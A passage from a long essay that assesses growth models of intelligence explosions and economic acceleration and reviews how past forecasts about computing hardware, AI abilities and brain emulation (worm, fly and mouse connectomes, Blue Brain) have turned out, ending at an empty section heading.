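where I is a system's intelligence, D is the effort and skill applied to improving it, and R is recalcitrance, or how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose people apply a constant effort and intelligence doubles every 18 months. Then dI/dt is proportional to I, so R must be falling as 1/I. If the system later does the work itself, D grows in proportion to I as well. That makes dI/dt proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth.

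Thorstad rejects the starting point, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper. He argues that hardware has doubled that quickly but intelligence hasn't, because each increase in hardware has produced a smaller gain in intelligence. If so, R has been rising, and if it rises in proportion to I, a self-improving system's intelligence grows only linearly. The dispute is partly about measurement, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. A chess program's rating might rise by a fixed number of points with each doubling of computing power, and whether that counts as slow depends on how much intelligence each point represents.

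The writer Ramez Naam also expects the loop to fade. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2. That AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team could, but the resulting system is only √2 times as intelligent as the AI, at 2.83. The next gain is 19 per cent, and the series levels off at 4, twice the first AI's intelligence. This assumes that each system works as a single designer for the same amount of time. A system that could work for longer, or run many copies of itself, could get past 4.

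Thorstad's critics point out that progress can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. Suppose computers did all the research on chips, and every doubling of chip density doubled the number of researchers. Each doubling needs 14 per cent more effort than the last, but with twice as many researchers it would take 57 per cent as long. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take 14 months and the one after that eight months, and chip density would become infinite in under five years. Thorstad accepts that strong enough growth assumptions can overcome diminishing returns, but he asks for better reasons to believe them.

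The five-year result is absurd, most likely because computers can't do everything. Engineers still have to build factories and test physical chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, identifies the time needed to go once around the feedback loop as the crucial quantity. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A system that squares its ability every year, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, grows far faster than exponentially, but its ability is still finite in every year. So even a very powerful feedback loop need not produce a mathematical singularity.

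*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor, as smartphone sales did when the market became saturated. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computing but thinks nobody will come near that limit this century. Nearer limits, such as factories or the supply of good training data, are harder to dismiss. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could substantially change AI systems' abilities in a short time. Even without a singularity, a few years of unusually fast research could bring forward an emulation that would otherwise take decades.

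### Acceleration in economic history

The world economy offers a longer record of growth than computers do. Robin Hanson, who criticised Sandberg's price curves, tried to find a pattern in it in *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He used estimates of world output going back two million years. One version of his model adds up several exponentials:

Y(t) = Σ aᵢ × 2^(t/Tᵢ),

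where each Tᵢ is a doubling time. A term with a short doubling time is negligible at first but eventually exceeds all the others, so growth stays steady for a long time and then jumps. Another version blends three modes of growth and lets the changes between them be sudden or gradual. In its best fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

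Each mode therefore grew about 140 to 250 times faster than the last. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of roughly 9 to 16 days. Each earlier mode had also multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next appeared. Hanson calculated that if industry does the same, a new mode could begin within the next century.

Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this, and even that may overstate the evidence. The pattern rests on two transitions, and the figures for prehistoric output are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. The doubling time of 6.3 years is also much shorter than any the world economy has achieved. It implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, while actual growth in recent decades has been roughly 3 per cent. Hanson's fitted change from farming to industry is gradual, so output could still be approaching the faster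 rate, but there is little sign of this. If we start from the actual doubling time of a little over 20 years, the next mode would still double output every month or two.

The model doesn't include a cause for the jump. Hanson has elsewhere proposed brain emulations, because an economy that could copy its workers could grow extremely quickly. But the historical pattern is equally compatible with some other cause, so an estimated date for the next growth mode can't be used as an estimate of when brain emulations will arrive.

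David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with continuous acceleration. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random part, the model is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY.

The growth rate is then sY^B + δ. Growth is exponential if B is zero and can be hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman added random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible histories and futures instead of a single curve. In his main fit, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

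Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the model leaves something out and that steady growth may be less stable than it looks. When he added natural resources to the equations, the modeled economy could also collapse. He notes that growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted. The shocks in his model are independent over time, so in the model a long slowdown is just a series of unlucky shocks. A lasting cause would make the projected date of 2047 too early, even if the rest of the model is right.

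A feedback loop between population and technology is a good candidate for the cause of past acceleration. For most of history, larger populations produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Roodman suggests that AI could restore it, because an economy could then turn its output directly into more workers and researchers. But if acceleration will resume only once AI can do most human work, his model can't predict when such AI will arrive. A forecaster would first have to estimate that date by other means, and could then estimate how much sooner the resulting growth might lead to digital minds.

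## How have long-range predictions about computing turned out?

Roodman's model needs a date for capable AI from another source. People have published predictions about computers and machine intelligence with dates attached since at least 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points, each showing the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. A chip with few components wastes money on packaging, and one with too many is likely to contain a defect, so the cost per component is lowest somewhere in between. That lowest-cost number had been doubling every year. Moore extended the line to 1975 and got 65,000 components.

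Moore was careful about how far he extended the trend. In a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, he expects the rate of increase to stay nearly constant for at least ten years and calls the longer term "a bit more uncertain". The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade instead of ten, so his forecast of thousandfold growth was too high by a factor of two, or one year early.

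In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) returned to the trend and examined its causes. He noted that the lines on a chip had shrunk from about 25 micrometres wide to 5, which fits roughly 25 times as many components into the same area. Chips had also become larger, and designers had learned to waste less space. Moore thought the savings from better layout were nearly exhausted, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years starting around 1980. He could not have predicted this by fitting a new curve to the same points, because they still lay close to the old line.

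The revised rate lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years for 50 years gives 77 billion, and Apple's M1 Max of 2021 had 57 billion. This comparison makes the forecast look a little more accurate than it was, since the M1 Max is also a much larger chip. Chipmakers and their suppliers also used the forecast to plan their investments, which helped it come true.

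Moore also predicted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the chips would be used in home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. All of these arrived, but he gave no dates, so nobody can judge his timing.

### Why processors never reached 10 GHz

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's 486 ran at 33 million cycles per second (33 MHz) in 1990, and its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 billion (1.5 GHz) in late 2000. Clock speed doubled about every 1.9 years over that period, and extending the trend gives 10 GHz in early 2006.

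The chip industry overestimated how fast clock speeds would rise, though Intel's forecast of transistor counts was accurate. In December 2000, Intel said it would be able to build processors with more than 400 million transistors running at 10 GHz within five to ten years. The 2001 edition of the industry's shared technology roadmap projected about 11.5 GHz for 2010. By early 2008 Intel was selling a processor with 410 million transistors, but it ran at about 3.2 GHz. The Pentium 4 had stalled at 3.8 GHz in 2004, when Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts.

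Heat was the main obstacle. A transistor uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k, it can switch k times as fast without making the chip hotter. This is called Dennard scaling. If the voltage stays the same, the smaller, faster transistors make the chip hotter.

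| | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² |

A typical new generation of chips had a k of about 1.4, so at a fixed voltage the heat from each square millimetre would double every generation. In the early 2000s, engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much below one volt, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. The leakage grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt that the switching voltage is reduced.

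This was easier to foresee from data on power than from data on clock speeds. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, pointed out that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor.

Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. More cores help only with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding cores can never make it more than ten times faster. Simulating neurons and training neural networks both split up well, so the end of rising clock speeds undermined forecasts of brain-scale computing less than it might have, though it still slowed both kinds of work.

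### Turing, Simon and Moravec

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questioning.

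Turing's storage forecast was very good. 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000 and some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine he used. But no program in 2000 came close to playing the imitation game as well as he had predicted. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, though it did so by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian writing in his second language. The language model GPT-4.5 passed more convincingly in 2025, when interrogators in five-minute games run by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The interrogators were right in only 27 per cent of games, which easily met Turing's threshold about 25 years later than he had predicted.

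Turing also underestimated how much storage a successful program would use. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators in the same study took for the human 56 per cent of the time, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he had in mind. (A smaller model might also have passed.)

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was much further off. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Four decades after that deadline, they still aren't.

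Simon based his forecast on early results from a program rather than on a trend in hardware. He and Newell had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and he expected similar methods to solve harder problems. But the number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of a proof or a chess game, so a method that works on short problems can be useless on longer ones.

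The roboticist Hans Moravec thought early machines had been too weak, and he tried to calculate when computers would be powerful enough. He compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion in images, then scaled up to the size of the brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the requirement at 10¹³ calculations per second, which he expected in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In a 1998 article, he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and added 100 million megabytes of memory, which he expected in cheap machines in the 2020s.

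Moravec's forecasts of processing power were accurate or, if anything, cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple computers that reached 10¹³ calculations per second for $5.2 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could match that speed at lower precision. A $2,000 card reached 10¹⁴ in 2025, but it had only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what Moravec thought a mind would need. Memory fell behind processing here, as it did in the supercomputers that Zanichelli and colleagues examined.

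The Virginia Tech machine did nothing like what a brain does. Moravec had not claimed that humanlike ability would arrive as soon as the hardware did, and in 1998 he guessed that computers would overtake people at everything in about half a century. It is too early to judge that forecast. But anyone who took his hardware date as the date of a humanlike machine would have been at least 20 years early.

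### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In 2010 he reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (meaning they would come true within a year or two), 17 partially correct and three wrong. If we count the first two groups as successes, his success rate was 86 per cent.

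Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought someone other than Kurzweil should grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, and they judged roughly as many wrong as right.

Some of the gap between the two scores comes from how people read the predictions. A sentence such as "people wear computers as jewellery" could mean that most people do or only that such jewellery is on sale. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong also divided the text into predictions differently, so they were not marking the same list. One reader added that misunderstandings probably counted against Kurzweil, because a garbled prediction is more likely to be false than true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his record hard to score.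 But Kurzweil faced the same problems when he marked himself, and he had an obvious reason to choose readings that favoured him.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Predictions about virtual reality lowered the score considerably. Kurzweil had expected ordinary phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room, and equally convincing artificial touch to be widely available.

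Kurzweil was also wrong about hardware, his strongest subject. He predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match his estimate of the brain's speed, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Allowing for inflation, that money would have bought about five of the best consumer graphics cards of the time. Together they could do about 5 × 10¹⁴ low-precision calculations per second, roughly a fortieth of what he predicted. Moravec thought a slower machine could match the brain and assumed a steadier trend, and his dates held up better.

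### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

A few famous forecasters may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that current forecasters were probably repeating the mistakes of earlier ones.

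They also tested the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which reworks the same data, likewise shows almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and how many years away the predicted date was.

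Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters.

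| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups did differ, though some were tiny. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. As with Caviola and Saad's specialists, the AGI researchers' earlier date may partly reflect who joins the field. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them.

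The cluster itself still appears in the recount, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. A reasonable forecaster who in 1980 saw an even chance of AI within 20 years could give the same estimate in 2000 if AI hadn't arrived and nothing had made it seem nearer or further away. Failed predictions also resemble the rest partly because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes nearly all the long-range ones.

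The optimism of AI's early years may be exaggerated too. All six pre-1980 predictions in the collection had timelines shorter than the overall median of 30 years. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger survey from the same period was not unusually optimistic. Simon's memorable confidence may not have been typical of his colleagues.

### Forecasts that were too slow

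In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. A program beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. Chess programs worked by searching through possible moves, but Go has far too many for that. The program that beat Lee had learned which moves were worth searching by studying human games and playing against itself.

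More recent forecasters have made the same kind of mistake, and their predictions are better recorded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI and other subjects. The table shows the average probability they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of competition mathematics, knowledge of academic subjects, and understanding of long texts.

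| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four such misses look much worse than one, which could be bad luck, but they are not independent. Language models improved at all these things at once, so a forecaster who did not foresee that would get all four wrong. The same forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more machines removing carbon dioxide from the air than the world had by 2024, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

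Later forecasters knew about these misses and still often underestimated progress. In late 2025, panellists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

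In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assesses the forecasts he made as a member of that panel. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall halfway back to its old pace. He had also been thinking in percentage points, and now argues that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12.

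One long-range forecast about AI in mathematics may have missed by decades. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems, about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have yet to verify the proof, which could take years.

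The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the professionals did better than every individual AI system.

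But some people did anticipate the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on several AI tests. On FrontierMath, for example, they predicted 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Their forecast was too low on a cybersecurity test (they predicted 62 per cent and the result was 82) and too high on a test of fixing software (they predicted 88 per cent and the result was 80.9).

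Even this group badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated from growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

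At least one forecast from the same period was too fast. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its measurable predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that actual progress was about 65 per cent as fast. They later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. According to Todd, it had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

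### From hardware to ability

The best of these forecasts were about quantities that engineers measured regularly and had several ways to improve. Chipmakers could add transistors by drawing finer lines, making larger chips or wasting less space. They could provide more computing for a dollar by making each processor faster or by using more processors, so the price of computing kept falling after clock speeds stalled. Clock speed depended much more on lowering the voltage, and when voltages stopped falling, clock speeds nearly stopped rising. A forecaster who had asked what each trend depended on would have had more confidence in Moore's forecast of transistor counts than in Intel's forecast of clock speeds.

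Predicting a machine's abilities from its hardware is harder because the hardware estimate leaves out how the machine acquires them. Moravec calculated the computing needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems first have to learn, which takes far more computing. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Virginia Tech's machine, at 10¹³ a second, would have taken roughly a thousand years to do them. It would also have needed a vast collection of text and a training method that nobody had yet invented.

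The forecasts that predicted too late a date often assumed that programs would keep using existing methods. Hut was right that the methods behind chess programs would not be enough to master Go for a very long time, but he didn't foresee that programs would learn to play it in another way. Simon had made the opposite mistake of expecting methods that worked on small problems to work on large ones.

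The failures therefore don't suggest a simple correction, such as adding 20 years to every prediction about AI. Someone who had applied that correction in 2022, based on Simon's and Kurzweil's errors, would have predicted an even later date for the Olympiad gold medal than the superforecasters did.

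## How have predictions about understanding and simulating brains turned out?

Forecasters have also set dates for simulating brains and explaining consciousness. Most of the famous dates were too early, even for very small brains. But there have also been errors of pessimism, as laboratories now do things that a Nobel laureate once called impossible.

### The worm

The longest-running case is *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published its connectome, the first for any animal. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The work took 15 years, and the map combined pieces of five worms.

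Zanichelli and colleagues describe the attempts to turn this map into a working model. A 2005 project simulated the worm's motor control but had to use machine learning to fill in quantities nobody had measured. OpenWorm, which volunteers and scientists launched in 2011, built a detailed virtual body that can crawl. Signals in that model run only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm can't respond to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, also sends sensory signals back to the neurons, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. It models 136 of the neurons and only this one kind of behaviour.

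The programmer Jeff Kaufman has suggested a harder test: teach a worm something, upload it, and check that the copy still knows it. In 2011 he expected researchers to manage this by about 2021, but nobody has come close. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2045 for emulating a worm, 59 years after the map of its nervous system was published.

The wiring diagram was not enough because it shows where neurons connect but not what passes between them. In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring diagram. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide,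 and no current model of the worm includes them.

The wiring also varies. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so one worm's wiring may not fit with another's activity when a modeller combines them. Recording the activity is difficult too. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which genetically modified neurons glow when active, but a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists its body into loops. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still and less than a third in one that moves freely.

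Another approach trains a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modelling the biology. With data from 284 worms, such networks can predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Their errors shrink steadily as the data grow, and the researchers estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take data from about 8,400 worms. That is 30 times as much data as anyone has used, and the trend may not hold that far. Even if it does, a network that predicts the worm's brain activity need not work the way the worm does.

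Some people reply that the worm has not been emulated because little effort has gone into emulation, and that progress could be quick if somebody paid for it. This view has some support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers also could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, so for the first two decades after the worm's wiring was mapped, nobody could have made the measurements that now seem necessary. On this view, 40 years without a digital worm is weak evidence about the next 40. It is still strong evidence that forecasters were wrong to treat the wiring diagram as most of the work.

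### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Money was less of a problem for the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which aimed to simulate a rodent's brain in great biological detail. In July 2009 he said at a TED conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible within ten years. He also promised that if the project succeeded, a hologram would speak at the conference.

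The European Union chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research programmes. It began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. By July 2014 neuroscientists were protesting in an open letter, and *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) reports that 750 of them signed it. They thought the project's approach was too narrow and its management too closed, and many considered a simulation of the whole brain premature. The immediate cause of the protest was a plan to drop much of the research on cognition from the project's core.

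A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project replaced its leadership, Markram lost control of it, and its focus moved from simulating a brain to building shared tools for neuroscience. It ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without producing a simulated human brain. Its achievements included a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-inspired chips, and personalised brain models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery.

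Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. Its largest detailed model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion connections. A rat's brain has about 50 times as many neurons, and a human's about 20,000 times as many.

Nobody had a wiring diagram for this tissue, so the researchers generated one. They placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities found in real cortex and let connections form wherever the branches came close. They then removed connections until the totals matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is realistic only statistically. It is one of many brains a rat could have had, and perhaps no rat has ever had one like it. The model reproduced several laboratory experiments, but some of the tests used whisker movements, and the model represents a part of the cortex that mostly doesn't handle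 whiskers.

Markram's prediction failed for a different reason from the forecasts of 10 GHz processors. Supercomputers kept improving, and his team used them, but they lacked data about actual brains, which a faster computer could not supply.

### A bet about consciousness

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness. This would be a pattern of brain activity, with a few defining features, that occurs when a person is conscious of something. Koch could win without anyone explaining why the pattern feels like something, which Chalmers considers a much harder problem.

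Koch had reasons for optimism. Brain scanners were improving quickly, and he and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had helped make consciousness a respectable subject for laboratory research. By 2023 researchers had proposed many possible signatures of consciousness but agreed on none. That June, Koch conceded the bet on stage in New York and handed over the wine.

At the same event, researchers presented a large experiment designed with supporters of two leading theories of consciousness, who had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. Participants looked at images while scanners and electrodes recorded their brains. Integrated information theory, which Koch favours, predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst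 of activity towards the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing.

Koch said he would make the same bet for another 25 years, to 2048. That is reasonable, since the experiment showed that rival theorists can agree on tests. But it also means that he expected to wait as long in 2023 as he had in 1998. Forecasters who hope that neuroscience will soon reveal which computers could be conscious should probably take this as a warning.

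### Counting simulated neurons

The number of neurons in a simulation is a rough measure of progress. Blue Brain's first simulated piece of cortex had about 10,000 neurons in 2007, and the model reached 4.2 million in 2024, doubling about every two years. At that rate, it would reach the human total of 86 billion in the early 2050s.

But researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already simulated 86 billion neurons, on the cluster of 14,000 graphics chips mentioned earlier. They estimated the connections from brain scans of a living person, who was one of the researchers, according to Schons. Each point in these scans covers a huge number of cells, so they couldn't show which neurons connect. The model also had five to ten times too few connections per neuron, and it ran up to about 120 times slower than a brain. The simulation can't think, speak or do much else that a person does,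 though someone who counted only neurons could say that Markram's prediction came true a few years late.

In 2015 the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith published a timeline that paired numbers of simulated neurons with the perceptual, motor and cognitive skills he expected them to support. He counted only neurons simulated in real time in a system that interacts with the world, and he assumed that their number would double every 18 months, or grow about tenfold in five years. He also expected ordinary computers to run into power limits, so that artificial agents would mostly use neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons.

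Neuromorphic hardware has kept pace with his timeline. IBM had a board of chips with 16 million simple neurons in 2014, and Intel's Hala Point had 1.15 billion in 2024, which is a doubling about every 19 months. But these machines have not shown the skills he expected more neurons to bring. Other AI systems have gained many of those skills, mostly while running on graphics chips and using networks that aren't models of any brain. His timeline extends further into the future, so neuromorphic chips may yet replace graphics chips.

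### Maps that once seemed impossible

In 1979 Francis Crick described it as impossible for neuroscientists to obtain the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the way all its neurons fire.

In 2025 a group of American laboratories called the MICrONS consortium published something close to what Crick had requested. They showed films to a mouse while recording activity in its visual cortex, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million connections among them. The request is still not fully met, because people have to correct the software's mistakes, and by January 2025 they had corrected the long output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. The cube is only about one 500th of the mouse's brain.

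In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. An earlier team had needed about 11 hours of human work per neuron. FlyWire's software did most of the tracing, which cut this to about 19 minutes, or 33 working years for the whole brain.

Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the map to build a model of about 127,000 of the neurons. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, and software predicts from the connections' appearance whether they excite or inhibit. The only number left to set was the strength of a single connection. The researchers chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire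 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

With that one adjustment, the model's predictions matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is impressive for such a simple model, and it shows that wiring can reveal more in some circuits than the history of worm research suggests. But if most of the neurons tested had no effect on behaviour, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score well too. The model also has no neuropeptides and can't learn, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

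Mapping has become much cheaper as well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent work on small animals. The cost therefore halved about every five years. Mapping a mouse neuron still costs more than $1,000, because mouse neurons are larger and have far more branches. Schons calculates that the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 to map a whole mouse brain for $1 billion, and to about one cent to map a human brain for the same amount.

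At the historical rate, the cost per neuron would reach $10 for mice around 2060 and one cent for humans around 2110, assuming both start at the same cost. Schons expects costs to fall much faster, because new software could remove most of the human checking, which accounts for most of the cost. One such program, Google's PATHFINDER, reduces the checking by a factor of about 80. If it works equally well on whole brains, costs will fall far faster than the historical rate.

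### How many neurons can researchers record?

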